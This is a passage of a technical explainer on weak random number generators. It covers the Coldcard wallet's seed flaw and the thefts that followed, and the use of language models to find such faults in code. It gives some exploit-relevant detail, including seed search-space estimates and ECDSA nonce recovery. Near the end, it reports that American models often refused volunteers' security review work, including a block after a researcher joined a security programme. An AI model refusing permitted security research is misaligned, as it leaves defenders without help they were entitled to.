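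If one result in ten is zero, the min-entropy of a 32-bit value falls from 32 bits to 3.3. A program that built its seed only from such values could not detect the fault from RDSEED's flag, which still indicated success. AMD confirmed that the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction were faulty and the 64-bit form was not. It issued corrected microcode and advised programmers to use the 64-bit form or treat a zero as a failure until the update was installed. Linux was less exposed than a program that relied on RDSEED alone, because its kernel combines several sources of randomness.

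Faults inside phones are harder to find because keys and generators are often in protected firmware that outsiders cannot inspect. *DroidCCT* (Moghimi, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's researchers tested phones remotely. Over two months in 2024, they had about 600 million Android devices perform cryptographic operations and send back the results. In about half of the tests, the device signed with a private key, *d*, that the researchers had supplied. Knowing *d* let them rearrange the ECDSA equation to find each nonce, *k* ≡ (*e* + *r*·*d*) / *s*, and test the nonces for patterns.

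The researchers sorted the nonces into about 48,000 groups by device model and software, and 30 groups failed. A group failed only if it produced at least two results with a probability below one in a billion. The failures are unlikely to be due to chance, because fewer than one such result was expected by chance among all 632 million. The failures involved 20 of 434 chipsets. Four from MediaTek gave weak random numbers in 14 device models, and six from Qualcomm gave weak nonces in eight models.

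Whether a biased nonce gives an attacker the key depends on the size of the bias and on how many signatures the attacker can collect. The tests can't show where a fault lies, because software can misuse a good hardware generator. MediaTek replied that the problems were in products whose secure firmware came from phone manufacturers or other companies.

The researchers also checked about a billion public keys that the devices had generated themselves. They found no weak elliptic-curve keys and 94 weak RSA keys, which Google traced to a flaw it had already corrected. Tests on a public key can detect very few kinds of weak randomness, so the elliptic-curve result is only limited evidence that those keys are secure.

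### What changed in Linux

The kernel's developers responded to the 2012 findings within months by collecting timings from more hardware events during start-up and mixing in details such as each device's network address. An attacker can often learn the address, so it adds no secrecy, but it stops identical devices from starting in identical states. This prevents shared keys and shared primes, even when the keys are still guessable.

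In 2014 Linux added a system call named getrandom, which makes programs wait only until the generator has first gathered enough entropy. In 2019 this wait caused some computers to hang during start-up, because nothing else was happening that could supply entropy. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, changed the kernel to generate entropy from small variations in the processor's timing when a program would otherwise have to wait. In 2020 /dev/random began to work like getrandom, and it no longer makes programs wait once the generator has gathered enough entropy.

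In 2022 Donenfeld tried to make /dev/urandom wait in the same way, but withdrew the change because some older systems could no longer start. Instead, the kernel tries to gather entropy from timing when a program reads /dev/urandom too early. This can fail on processors without a precise enough clock, in which case the program still receives weak numbers.

The same year, Linux began reseeding its generator when a virtual machine is restored from a snapshot. Many virtual machine systems give each copy a new identifying number, and the kernel reseeds when that number changes. This does not reseed generators that programs keep in their own memory, such as OpenSSL's. In 2024 Linux began offering programs a fast generator that runs in their own memory but reseeds whenever the kernel's generator does. When a process forks, the kernel erases the child's copy of the generator's state.

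## The Coldcard wallet, whose sound generator was never called

Coinkite, a Canadian company, sells the Coldcard, a hardware wallet for keeping bitcoin offline for years. The device contains a sound hardware random number generator, but for more than five years its built-in software, or firmware, created wallet seeds with a simple PRNG instead. The hardware generator worked throughout, and the firmware used it for less important tasks. In late July 2026 thieves began emptying Coldcard owners' wallets, and eventually took about 1,800 bitcoin.

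### A change of library in 2021

Until early 2021, the Coldcard's firmware read 32 bytes from the hardware generator in the device's main chip whenever a user created a wallet. Coinkite then moved its elliptic-curve calculations to the library used by Bitcoin Core, the standard Bitcoin software. Coinkite's *Technical Deep Dive into the Entropy Issue* (2026) explains that this meant adding libngu, which makes these calculations available to MicroPython, a compact version of Python for small chips. During the move, the developers also switched wallet-seed generation to a random function in libngu. They expected this function to use the same hardware generator.

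Whether it did depended on a setting that three separately written pieces of code handled differently. Engineers at the payments company Block traced the logic in Block's *Predictable RNG Fallback and 32-Bit Reseed in COLDCARD Firmware*. In plain pseudocode, it comes to three lines:

```
Coldcard:     set HARDWARE_RNG to 0
libngu:       if HARDWARE_RNG is not defined, stop the build
MicroPython:  if HARDWARE_RNG is 0, use the software generator
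```

Coldcard's developers set the value to 0 because they had written their own code for the hardware generator and thought they didn't need MicroPython's. The second line was meant to stop anyone from building libngu without a hardware generator, with the error message "get a HW TRNG plz". But it tested only whether the setting was defined, and a setting of 0 is still defined, so the build went ahead. MicroPython's code tested the value itself and, because it was 0, supplied Yasmarang, a small statistical PRNG that had been part of MicroPython since 2018.

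The build could still have failed at the last step, when a tool called the linker joins the pieces of a program by matching function names. libngu gets its random numbers from a function named rng_get. Coldcard's hardware code used other names for its functions, so the only rng_get in the firmware was MicroPython's software version. That version returned the type of number libngu required, and the linker reported no error.

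Block dates the first affected release, version 4.0.0, to 17 March 2021. Coinkite's advisories begin with version 4.0.1, and its later postmortem dates the change to 29 March. WuBlockchain, in *Coldcard's Five-Year Vulnerability*, advised owners who had created a seed with 4.0.0 to treat it as affected.

### Why mixing and hashing did not help

Yasmarang started from part of the main chip's identification number and readings from the device's timers. The chip's number never changes, and an attacker can narrow down the timer readings. After that, the generator received no new input. The firmware processed its output in several steps before turning it into a wallet seed, and someone reading the code could have mistaken each step for a safeguard.

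First, libngu XORed every number from MicroPython's generator with one from a second Yasmarang generator of its own. A secret, random second stream would have hidden the first completely, but this one started from constants in the public source code.

The toy generator from the earlier sections produces 6, 1 and 8 from a secret seed of 7. A second copy that always starts from 2 produces 13, 4 and 7. XORing the two streams gives 11, 5 and 15, a sequence that neither copy would produce alone. But an attacker who knows about the second copy can XOR its numbers with the output from each of the sixteen possible first seeds, so there are still only sixteen possible results.

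Two checks on the output did not help either. libngu rejected any number from rng_get that matched the previous one, because a broken hardware generator may repeat itself. A working PRNG rarely repeats a number, so it would usually pass this check. The wallet code also required the 32 bytes to contain more than four different values, which almost any PRNG's output does.

The firmware then hashed the 32 bytes with SHA-256, which added no entropy, just as MD5 had added none to Cotonti's tokens.

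With the Mk4 model in March 2022, Coinkite added randomness from two secure elements, chips that protect secrets against physical tampering. Coinkite described this as "a backup to a backup". One chip supplied 32 bytes that included fresh randomness. The other supplied eight, but Block found that these came from a page of stored data, not from the chip's random number command. The firmware hashed all 40 bytes together, which could have produced up to 256 unpredictable bits, but kept only four bytes (32 bits) of the result.

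Those four bytes replaced one word of the state of libngu's generator. The reseed left the rest of that state, and MicroPython's generator, unchanged. For any given state of those unchanged parts, it could therefore lead to at most 2^32 different output streams, however good the secure elements were. If the firmware had seeded a CSPRNG with the whole hash, the Mk4 would probably have been safe even without its main hardware generator.

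### How many seeds an attacker must try

Coinkite estimated the search space at about 40 bits for the Mk2 and Mk3 and about 72 bits for the later Mk4, Q and Mk5. The design target was 128 bits. Block's figures are similar, at 2^40.7 and 2^73.3 candidates, but Block treats them as loose upper bounds.

The first figure is the product of the ranges of three timer readings. On the older models, a fast counter has 80,000 possible values, the time of day has 86,400 and the fraction of a second has 256, which gives about 1.8 trillion combinations, or 2^40.7. On the later models, the counter has 120,000 values and the 32-bit reseed multiplies the total by 4.29 billion, which gives 2^73.3.

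Multiplying the ranges treats the three readings as independent, but they all depend on when the device was switched on and how long it took to reach the first call to the generator. Some may hardly vary. The table shows how much the result depends on what the attacker can work out, assuming the attacker knows the chip's number and how many random numbers the device had already generated.

| Timer readings the attacker lacks | Mk2 and Mk3 | Mk4, Q and Mk5 |
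|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2^32 |
| The fast counter | 2^16.3 | 2^48.9 |
| All three, counted as independent | 2^40.7 | 2^73.3 |

At the rate assumed for Ill Bloom, a trillion phrases in 30 hours, a search up to the ceiling for the older models takes about 53 hours. For the later models, the time ranges from eight minutes to 39 million years. The owner of an Mk4 therefore learns little about how safe their money is from an estimate of 72 bits. According to CoinLab's *Coinkite Publishes Coldcard Postmortem* (2026), nobody has independently established the 72-bit figure.

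An attacker who doesn't know the chip's number has more candidates to try, but fewer than the number's 96 bits suggest. The generator used only 32 of those bits and XORed them with the fast counter, so the result has at most 2^32 possible values. Netscape lost entropy in a similar way when it added two overlapping process numbers. If the attacker also doesn't know what earlier calls were made to the generator, the search grows by a factor equal to the number of plausible call histories.

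Block published its analysis on 30 July, while the thefts were under way, and did not test a complete attack on real devices. The code shows that the seeds were weak, but it remains uncertain how much work it takes to find a particular one.

Other secrets besides wallet seeds were at risk, because the firmware used the same random function for temporary encryption keys, generated passwords and paper wallets, which are single Bitcoin keys that a user prints out. One option made an extra-long password by running the seed generator twice, but this did not double the entropy because both halves came from the same stream. Guessing a paper-wallet key takes less computation than guessing an ordinary seed, because the firmware used the generator's output directly as the key, without the slow BIP39 calculation.

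### The thefts and how analysts counted them

Galaxy Research, the research arm of a digital-asset company, used Bitcoin's public record to reconstruct the first thefts. Thieves emptied 1,196 addresses of 1,082.65 bitcoin, worth about $70.2 million, in 41 minutes, according to *Bitcoin losses linked to Coldcard vulnerability grow to $70 million* (2026) in The Block, a news site unrelated to the company Block. The transfers started at 01:10 UTC on 30 July, when it was still the evening of 29 July in Canada, and some accounts date them to 29 July.

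Early observers saw only some of the transfers, involving about 500 addresses and 594 bitcoin. One possible victim mentioned using a Coldcard. Rodolfo Novak, Coinkite's chief executive, at first rejected the conclusion that the device was flawed and suggested that the owners might have imported seed phrases that were already compromised or weak. Coinkite warned about the Mk3 within about 30 hours of the first transfers. It initially thought the later models were unaffected, but added them to the list of affected models as Block and others continued their analysis.

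Two more waves followed. By 1 August, Galaxy had linked 4,585 addresses and 1,367.05 bitcoin to the three waves. The money moved in similar ways in the first two, which suggests that one operator was behind both. According to *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack* (Grigera Naón, 2026), the third ran from midday on Friday 31 July to Saturday morning and took 208 bitcoin from 1,912 addresses. Its transactions were structured differently. A second group may have worked from the analysis Block had published the day before the third wave began, or the first thief may simply have changed tools.

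On 3 August Galaxy noticed what looked like a fourth wave. Suspicious transactions were appearing at about 13.8 per Bitcoin block, compared with 0.3 in a period before the thefts. If all of them were thefts, the total would reach about 2,055 bitcoin, according to The Block's *Bitcoin losses from Coldcard hack could swell to $130 million* (2026). But worried owners were also moving their money to new addresses, and a transfer by an owner can look much like a theft. Galaxy had already removed 89 addresses as false positives because they required signatures from several keys. Five weeks later it had not confirmed the fourth wave.

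By mid-August, Galaxy had counted about 1,779 stolen bitcoin from 190 victims and more than 8,600 addresses. In September, the operator of the third wave spent money from a previously unknown group of 58 addresses together with known stolen funds. The Block's *Coldcard exploiter moves 45% of funds stolen from 'Wave 3' attacks* (2026) reported that counting these probable victims would raise the total to 1,806 bitcoin, then worth $143.9 million. At that point, 82% of all the stolen money was still in the addresses where the thieves had first sent it.

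These totals are estimates from patterns such as identical fees, the age of the coins and the way transactions combined them. Galaxy did not verify that a Coldcard with weak firmware had generated each address. When WuBlockchain reviewed the evidence in August, nobody had publicly reconstructed a victim's phrase from scratch and matched it to an emptied address. The count may also be too low, because a theft that doesn't fit the patterns is hard to tell from an ordinary payment.

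By 18 November, Coinkite had matched 300 customer support requests about losses to 242 accounts, about 0.2% of its estimated users. It expects the true number of victims to be higher, because it doesn't hold customers' money and learns of a loss only if the owner reports it.

### What the reviewers checked

Coinkite published an 18-page postmortem on 24 November 2026, dated the day before. According to CoinLab's account of it, at least 15 independent reviews missed the fault between 2021 and 2026. The code was public throughout, so anyone else could have looked for the fault.

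The fault was hard to find partly because of where it lay. The firmware includes libngu and MicroPython as submodules, separate projects with their own code. Coinkite explained in *Adding to the Public Record on Our Ongoing Investigation*, from 4 August, that most internal and outside reviews concentrate on cryptography and on the code that handles Bitcoin transactions. Neither area contained the error. Someone reading only Coldcard's own code would have seen wallet-seed generation calling a function named random.bytes, and a comment beside the setting that read "We have our own version of this code."

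A reviewer who looked for the hardware generator would also have found it. Coinkite's own review confirmed that the generator's code was in the finished firmware. But that code served other functions, and nobody had followed the calls from wallet creation through both submodules to see which version of rng_get they reached. Even a reviewer who opened the right file in libngu would have seen a check that appeared to guarantee a hardware generator. To notice the mistake, they had to know that Coldcard's configuration defined the setting as 0 and that MicroPython had a software function also named rng_get.

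The fault was hard to find in the project's commits, the recorded sets of changes to its code. *When random.bytes() runs but doesn't work* (Dusty Daemon, 2026) reports that the commit that turned the setting off changed 1,534 lines and was described only as "runs". A related commit in libngu changed about 1,000 lines and was described only as "x". Citadel21's *The Paranoid Wallet* describes a single commit that removed an established cryptography library, added libngu and reworked the files that generate wallet seeds. Reviewers find it hard to examine one critical line closely among so many others.

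Dusty Daemon, who develops other Bitcoin software, suspects that Coldcard's developer turned the setting off as a quick way to get rid of an error. Coldcard's new code and MicroPython's both defined an object with the same name, which would have prevented the firmware from compiling, and turning the setting off removed one of the two. This fits the code, but it is a guess about the developer's reasoning. The developer himself says he believed that turning it off would leave out both of MicroPython's versions.

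Coldcard also has reproducible builds, which let outsiders compile the published source code and confirm that the result matches the firmware Coinkite distributes. This check can expose anything secretly added to the firmware, but it could not reveal this fault because the published source code contained it too.

Using the device gave no warning either. It produced valid recovery phrases that differed from one another and looked random.

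### The repair

Coinkite released corrected firmware for all affected models on 31 July. The new version leaves out MicroPython's software generator and connects rng_get to the hardware. The build now stops unless Coldcard's own code supplies that function. In October, the security firm Keylabs confirmed the repair in the four firmware files it examined. According to Coinkite's *CURRENT SECURITY STATUS* page, such checks cover particular mechanisms and are not a complete audit.

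As with Ill Bloom, owners of old seeds have to create a new one and transfer their money. Coinkite makes an exception for anyone who added at least 50 private dice rolls when creating the seed. A fair die gives log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, per roll, so 50 rolls supply about 129 bits on their own. A strong additional passphrase makes an attack harder, but Coinkite still advises users who have one to replace the seed.

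Since 20 August, the firmware has required every user to contribute some randomness. The current version requires 50 dice rolls, 128 coin flips or at least 65 key presses with unpredictable timing. The device mixes this input with randomness from its own hardware sources. Fifty fair rolls would now protect the seed even if all the hardware sources failed, provided the mixing works. In September Coinkite released a tool that lets users independently check the mixing of dice rolls and coin flips.

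### AI reviews before and after the thefts

Novak suggested on 31 July that the thieves might have used AI to find the flaw, and called the incident "a sober reality of the new AI paradigm." Coinkite went further in its technical account, arguing that because the code was public, the company had to assume someone had used AI to review it. By November, Coinkite was more cautious. According to CoinLab, the postmortem treats who the thieves were and how they found the flaw as unknown, and offers no evidence that they used AI.

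Coinkite's experience suggests that the flaw was hard for AI models to find. A few weeks before the thefts, it had one of the best available models review its code for security problems. The model missed the flaw and found nothing else serious. After the thefts, Coinkite tested the code with Kimi K3, Claude Fable and Codex 5.6, and reported on 4 August that none of them had found the flaw.

Some users reported the opposite. According to WuBlockchain, one user said that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found the faulty path in about eight minutes. Another reported that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, took about 20 minutes. Nobody has independently reproduced either result, and the users did not fully disclose which version of the code they used or how they set up the models.

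Both sets of results may be accurate, possibly because the models received different code. Git, the tool developers use to download such projects, does not fetch submodules by default. A model that received only Coldcard's main repository could have seen the setting of 0, but not the mistaken check or the software generator. Coinkite has not published enough detail to show whether this happened in its own tests, but it advised other teams to test AI review specifically on how their submodules and builds fit together.

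The result also depends on the instructions given to the model. Before the thefts, a reviewer had to ask whether anything was wrong in the firmware. Afterwards, a user could ask why the wallet seeds were predictable, and that question already includes the fact that a fault exists, what kind it is and where to start looking. The model then only has to follow one chain of function calls until it reaches something other than the hardware generator.

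Suppose, for illustration, that a project has 2,000 functions, one of them is faulty, and a model wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones. A review of the whole project produces about 20 false alarms, and the developers have to recognise the real fault among them, if the model flags it at all. If the user already knows that the fault is in one of the 20 functions involved in creating a seed, the model produces only about 0.2 false alarms on average and can spend far more time on each function.

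A later test may be easier for other reasons too. Block had published the exact cause on 30 July, and Coinkite's fix was public a day later. A model with internet access could have read about it, and one given the corrected code could have seen what had changed. People are also more likely to post about a model that found the flaw in eight minutes than about one that failed. A fair comparison would give several models the complete code from before the thefts, with no internet access and only a general request to look for vulnerabilities, and would count every failure.

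Once the cause was known, AI seems to have made the flaw easier to exploit. Bitcoin Optech (2026), a technical newsletter for Bitcoin developers, reported that several developers had immediately reproduced the attack with help from frontier models. It did not name the models or describe exactly what the developers had reproduced. The developers could also start from a description of the flaw, which is a different task from finding it. But if the report is right, owners have very little time to move their money after such a description appears. Bitcoin Optech told readers to assume that thieves were already exploiting the flaw.

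The timing of the thefts is only weak evidence that AI was involved. They came five years after the fault appeared and two months after the first Ill Bloom thefts, and by then models had become much better at reviewing code. But thieves had exploited the similar Milk Sad flaw by July 2023, when language models were far less capable, nearly seven years after it entered Libbitcoin's public code. A person could have found the Coldcard flaw in the same way, possibly well before July 2026, and waited for the wallets to hold more money.

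## Finding weak generators by reading code

To find weak randomness in source code, a reviewer must find the call that generates a number, decide whether security depends on that number, trace which implementation runs in the version users receive, and estimate what an attacker could know about its inputs. Simple search tools have long been able to find the calls. Coldcard's reviewers missed the fault because nobody traced the implementation, which required reading three projects together. Language models could add most to the older tools at this tracing step.

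### From a suspicious call to a vulnerability

Static analysers check source code without running it. Semgrep and CodeQL, two widely used ones, apply rules that describe suspicious code, such as "report every use of Java's Random class". Suppose a program contains these two lines:

```
int delay = new Random().nextInt(1000);   // milliseconds before retrying
long token = new Random().nextLong();     // goes into a password-reset link
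```

A simple rule reports every use of a weak generator, whether it creates a password or sets how long a program waits before it retries. Only the password is a vulnerability, because nobody gains anything by predicting the wait. A more elaborate rule follows each value through the program and reports it only if it reaches a password, a cookie or a key. That works as long as the rule's author has listed every destination that matters. But names can be ambiguous, and a variable called "token" may hold a login secret or one word of a text that the program is splitting up. A human reader or a language model can usually tell which from the surrounding code.

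Tracing the implementation is harder, because the answer may be spread over several files:

```
orders.js:       id = makeId()
ids.js:          makeId = settings.strongIds ? secureId : quickId
settings.json:   strongIds = false
```

If the setting is true, the middle line selects secureId, which uses a CSPRNG. Otherwise it selects quickId, which uses Math.random(). A rule can flag quickId, but it would also do so if the setting were true and quickId never ran. Only someone who reads all three files can tell which function generates the order numbers. In Coldcard, a build setting similarly determined which generator ran.

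Rules also depend on names, so a rule that lists known weak generators will miss one that a programmer has invented. A rule that treats anything called SecureRandom as safe will miss a weak class with that name.

The code often doesn't show what an attacker could know. Cotonti's tokens, for example, were easier to guess because the server's replies revealed the time. So a reviewer has to know how people use the program as well as how it works. A pattern rule can label a call as weak, but it can't determine whether an attacker would have to search a thousand candidates or 2^60.

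### What Claude found in jsrsasign

jsrsasign is a JavaScript library that makes keys and digital signatures. On 28 March 2026, Anthropic's model Claude found that the version for Node.js generated its secrets from predictable numbers. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-110HTZ5M* describes the fault.

The library has a class called SecureRandom, which fills a 256-byte seed and stretches it with the old stream cipher ARC4. In a web browser, it fills the seed from the browser's cryptographic generator, which it finds at window.crypto. Node.js has no window object, so the Node.js package defines an empty one, presumably to let code written for browsers run. In simplified form:

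```
package wrapper:   window = {}
seeding code:      if window.crypto exists, fill the seed from it
                   otherwise, fill it from Math.random() and the clock
```

The empty object has no `crypto` property, so the second branch always ran. Node.js had a secure generator, available through its cryptography module and, from version 19, at `globalThis.crypto`, but the library checked neither place. The Coldcard had the same kind of failure.

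The 2,048-bit seed was easier to guess than its length suggested. It combined 128 calls to Math.random(), each supplying 16 bits, with two closely related clock readings. All those calls drew on V8's xorshift128+ generator, whose 128-bit state an attacker can recover from a few other outputs. The attacker then mainly needs the time at which the program loaded the library, which has few plausible values.

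A person can check the facts in Claude's argument by reading. The stand-in window object has no secure generator, and a search of the package finds no mention of the Node.js function that would supply one, so the weak branch runs every time. ECDSA nonces, private keys and the primes for RSA keys all come from SecureRandom. Anyone who has one signature and knows its nonce can compute the signer's private key.

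Whether the library put a particular server in danger depended on the application around it. Anthropic assumes in its report that the attacker sees some outputs of Math.random(), for example in request identifiers. A server that never revealed any would have been much harder to attack.

A pattern rule could have reported the call to Math.random() in the seeding code. It would also have reported the call for browsers, where that line normally never runs, so a developer could easily have dismissed the warning. The signing code looks even less suspicious, because it only calls a class named SecureRandom.

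The security firm Calif reviewed the finding, judged it a "true positive" of high severity and handled the disclosure. Anthropic's timeline dates both the message to the maintainer and the release of a patch to 12 April 2026. The maintainer acknowledged the report on 28 May, and Anthropic published the details on 17 August. The security company Aikido lists versions 4.1.2 to 11.1.1 as affected and 11.1.2 as fixed. Its entry also mentions modern browsers, whereas Anthropic traces the fault to the Node.js package.

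Claude based its report on static analysis. Anthropic labelled it "not yet dynamically reproduced" and attached no program demonstrating the attack. Calif's verdict and the patch make it likely that the fault was real, but Anthropic's record doesn't show how Calif checked it. Reading the code gives good evidence that the weak branch ran, because only a few lines determine whether it does. It gives weaker evidence of how hard it would be to attack a live server, since a busy program may call Math.random() an unknown number of times between the values an attacker sees and the ones that filled the seed.

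Someone had found a different flaw in jsrsasign's random numbers only days earlier. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4599* (2026), dated 23 March, describes faulty comparisons that let out-of-range values through, which biased the nonces of DSA signatures. Version 11.1.1 corrected the comparisons but still filled its seed from Math.random(). Both flaws could expose the same private keys. A reviewer could understand the faulty comparisons from one file, but the seeding flaw depended on how the wrapper and the seeding code worked together.

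In July 2026 nearly the same fault appeared in sm-crypto, a JavaScript library for the Chinese national encryption and signature standards. According to GitLab's *GHSA-vh45-f885-3848* (2026), sm-crypto got its random numbers from another library, jsbn, which also checked only window.crypto for a secure generator. In Node.js, jsbn fell back on Math.random() and the clock. A reviewer who read only sm-crypto's code would again have seen a call to SecureRandom. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-73567* (2026) notes that an attacker would need to observe outputs of Math.random() and estimate when the program made the key.

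This time the finder reproduced the whole attack against the published packages, which makes Claude's untested argument about jsrsasign more credible. GitLab classifies the flaw as CWE-338 and lists version 0.5.0 as the fix. Its entry doesn't credit an AI model. The finder may have worked without one, or may have learned what to look for from jsrsasign's April patch.

### Detection rates on test programs

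Most measurements of how well tools find weak randomness use the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of 2,740 small Java programs. It has 493 programs for CWE-330, the broad class for insufficiently random values. Of these, 218 are vulnerable and 275 are safe but look similar.

Ordinary rules classify all of these programs correctly. *QASecClaw* (Ameen, Alam and Islam, 2026) found that Semgrep reported every vulnerable program in this class and none of the safe ones. CodeQL did equally well in *ZeroFalse* (Iranmanesh et al., 2025), with 218 correct alerts and no false ones. The task is easy for rules because the programs call standard generators by their usual names, so a short list of names is enough to separate the weak generators from the sound ones.

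Ameen and colleagues also had a language model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, review Semgrep's alerts and discard the false ones. Across all classes of weakness, it removed 496 of 560 false alarms but also discarded 40 real vulnerabilities. For weak randomness, Semgrep raised no false alarms, and the model kept all 218 correct alerts.

A small model working alone did far worse. In *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the same programs to Qwen3-8B, which has about eight billion parameters, and told it to answer without explanation.

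| Reviewer | Vulnerable programs reported (of 218) | Safe programs reported (of 275) |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 218 | 0 |
| CodeQL | 218 | 0 |
| Semgrep, then Qwen 3.5 Plus | 218 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B alone | 133 | 167 |

Qwen3-8B flagged 61% of the vulnerable programs and 61% of the safe ones as vulnerable, so its answers did not help distinguish the two. The scoring counted any claim of a vulnerability, so some of the 167 false alarms may have concerned something other than random numbers.

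Chen and colleagues think the model had a partial memory of names such as Random and SecureRandom and applied it carelessly. In a later experiment, they trained it on vulnerable C and C++ code, then gave it the Java programs as syntax trees instead of text. A syntax tree contains the same names but surrounds them with a description of the code's structure. The false-alarm rate for weak randomness fell by 53 percentage points, more than for any other class, which suggests the model had been responding to familiar words. Across all classes, the change also made the model miss more real vulnerabilities.

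Larger models do better, particularly as agents that can open files and run commands. *Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 could recognise false alarms from four static analysers. Of the 275 safe programs in the weak-randomness class, it correctly dismissed about 142 (51.6%) from a single prompt and about 264 (96.0%) as an agent.

This improvement is less relevant to randomness than it appears. *Sifting the Noise* counted a program as reported if an analyser raised any alert, and by that measure Semgrep and CodeQL had a false-alarm rate of 100% in this class. Neither tool confused safe and weak generators in the other two studies, so most of the alerts Claude dismissed were probably about something other than randomness.

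An agent that dismisses alerts may also dismiss real vulnerabilities. In the same study, Claude wrongly rejected 314 of 1,411 vulnerable programs, or 22%. The error rate was highest for weak hashing (84.5%) and weak encryption (77%), where Claude sometimes treated a real flaw as just a departure from good practice. Subtracting the study's figures for the other classes leaves 18 wrong rejections for weak randomness and path traversal combined, so Claude wrongly rejected at most 18 of the 218 weak-randomness programs, or about 8%.

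There is much less evidence on CWE-338, the narrower class for weak PRNGs. *CheckerBench* (2026) asked agents to write new rules for static analysers, and included only two cases from this class. Three of the seven models succeeded in both, and the other four in one. A model that succeeds half the time would get both right one time in four, so these results don't show which models are better.

### Whole projects and the effect of a hint

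Each OWASP program fits in a short file with a few helper files, but real faults such as Coldcard's don't. In tests on whole applications, language models did better than rule-based scanners. *RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) tested 15 scanners on 26 deliberately insecure Python applications with 676 known vulnerabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6, run as an agent, found 49.8% of them, and 78.5% of its reports were correct. Semgrep found 17.5%, with 20.5% of its reports correct.

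Pellew and Raza work for Kolega.Dev, whose own scanner found 80.9% of the vulnerabilities, more than any other tool, although only 38.8% of its reports were correct. They published their data so that others could check the results. The applications are public, so the models may have seen descriptions of the flaws in training. More importantly for random numbers, Pellew and Raza say their collection has too few cryptographic weaknesses. The models' lead plausibly extends to weak generators, because tracing a call through an application is the kind of work they do better than rule-based scanners, but the study doesn't measure this.

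A scanner that receives a whole application has to choose which code to examine. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much it helps to make that choice for the model. The company, which develops the Semgrep analyser, used two flaws that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found in the network code of the operating systems OpenBSD and FreeBSD. Neither flaw involves random numbers. Five models received either the entire file or only the function containing the flaw, and each made eight attempts at each task.

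The table combines the results of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and counts attempts whose main finding was at least partly right.

| Flaw | Entire file | Function alone |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | 0 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| FreeBSD | 2 of 24 | 24 of 24 |

Accepting partly right answers is generous, because the OpenBSD flaw requires three conditions and only one of the 24 attempts on the function alone described all of them. Gemini missed that flaw every time, even when given only the function. Of the two models with downloadable weights, Qwen 3.6 Plus did about as well as Opus on the single functions. The other, DeepSeek R1, once described all the parts of the OpenBSD flaw and then labelled the code safe.

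The experiment probably exaggerates how useful the hint would be in practice, because Semgrep showed the models only faulty functions and so did not measure false alarms. A model that called every function faulty would do well on such a test. Semgrep also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that developers should use conventional tools to find suspicious code and then have a model examine it. Still, with the same general request, the same models went from 2 successes in 48 attempts to 40 when given the hint.

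A project may have thousands of functions, but usually only a few call a random number generator, and a simple search can list them. This gives a model good places to start reading, even if the results don't show which calls are dangerous.

Reading a single function may still not be enough to find the weakness. The Coldcard function that created wallet seeds looked sound, and so did the signing code in jsrsasign. In such cases, it helps to give the reader a question, such as "which function supplies these bytes in the finished build?", and access to everything needed to answer it.

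*Sifting the Noise* shows how much access to other files matters. In a second test, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 a sample of 50 alerts from five recent C and C++ projects. The alerts covered other kinds of flaw, such as integer overflow, and 22 of them were false. As an agent, Claude recognised 21 of the false ones. When the researchers stopped it from opening other files, the share of all alerts it judged correctly fell from 96% to 44%. It usually answered that it didn't know, because it could no longer find the evidence.

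When the researchers put the files that the agent had opened into a single prompt, Claude recognised only 8 of the 22 false alarms, the same number as with no extra files. The agent seems to have benefited from following one reference at a time and deciding what to read next.

Iranmanesh et al. had more success with a single prompt and more selective material. They gave ten models the lines of code a value passes through, in order, and a short checklist for the type of flaw. On 58 alerts from real Java projects, nine of the models improved. GPT-5 recognised 32 of the 35 false alarms without dismissing a real vulnerability. Because the models received the path and the checklist together, we can't tell which helped more. For a weak generator, the equivalent path would lead from the secret back to the code that produced its bytes.

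### Large reviews and how many findings hold up

After the Coldcard thefts, volunteers calling themselves the Bitcoin Red Team began using language models to review the open-source software on which Bitcoin depends. A developer known as Calle led the group with Rob Hamilton, who heads the Bitcoin insurer AnchorWatch. Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitcoin Red Team Finds 85 Critical Flaws Across 390 Open Source Repos* reported that after 27.5 hours the group had recorded 4,962 findings in 390 projects and rated 85 of them critical and 635 high.

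The group spent more than $40,000, or roughly $8 per finding, on several models, including Kimi K3, Claude Fable and GLM-5.2. It also wrote software to direct the models, reproduce the flaws and prepare reports for developers. Hamilton said the models sometimes detected signs of a problem but lacked specialised knowledge, and that an engineer who knew the subject could then get much better results.

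By 8 August the group had scanned 501 projects and had 7,958 findings, 1,280 of them of high or critical severity, according to Bitcoin Magazine's *Chinese AI Beats Restricted OpenAI and Anthropic Cybersecurity Models, Bitcoin Industry Warns*. Most of the computing budget went to Chinese models, partly because American ones often refused the work. Hamilton said that OpenAI's system blocked him even after he joined its programme for security researchers.

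These totals count what the models and volunteers reported, and the number of real flaws may be very different. Calle said maintainers had validated many of the critical and high-severity reports, but Bitcoin Magazine doesn't give a number. It also doesn't give the number of findings that concerned random numbers, even though a random number flaw had prompted the effort. Calle singled out one type of flaw, memory errors in C programs.

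Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure dashboard (2026) describes a similar effort in more detail. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities in open-source software. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2% of those reviewed. Maintainers had patched 629.

There is little reason to assume that Anthropic's confirmation rate applies to the Red Team's first 4,962 findings, because the two efforts used different models, instructions and projects. If it did, about 4,700 of those findings would be real. The rate may not even apply to Anthropic's own remaining candidates, since Anthropic sends the most serious ones for review first. It also does not measure how many flaws the models missed.

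The dashboard has no separate rate for weak randomness. It lists more than 90 public CVE records, most of them for memory errors and none for a weak random number generator. The closest is a repeated nonce in the encryption library wolfSSL. But the jsrsasign finding isn't among these records, and Anthropic keeps the details of most findings secret until their disclosure period ends, so the undisclosed findings may include other weak generators.

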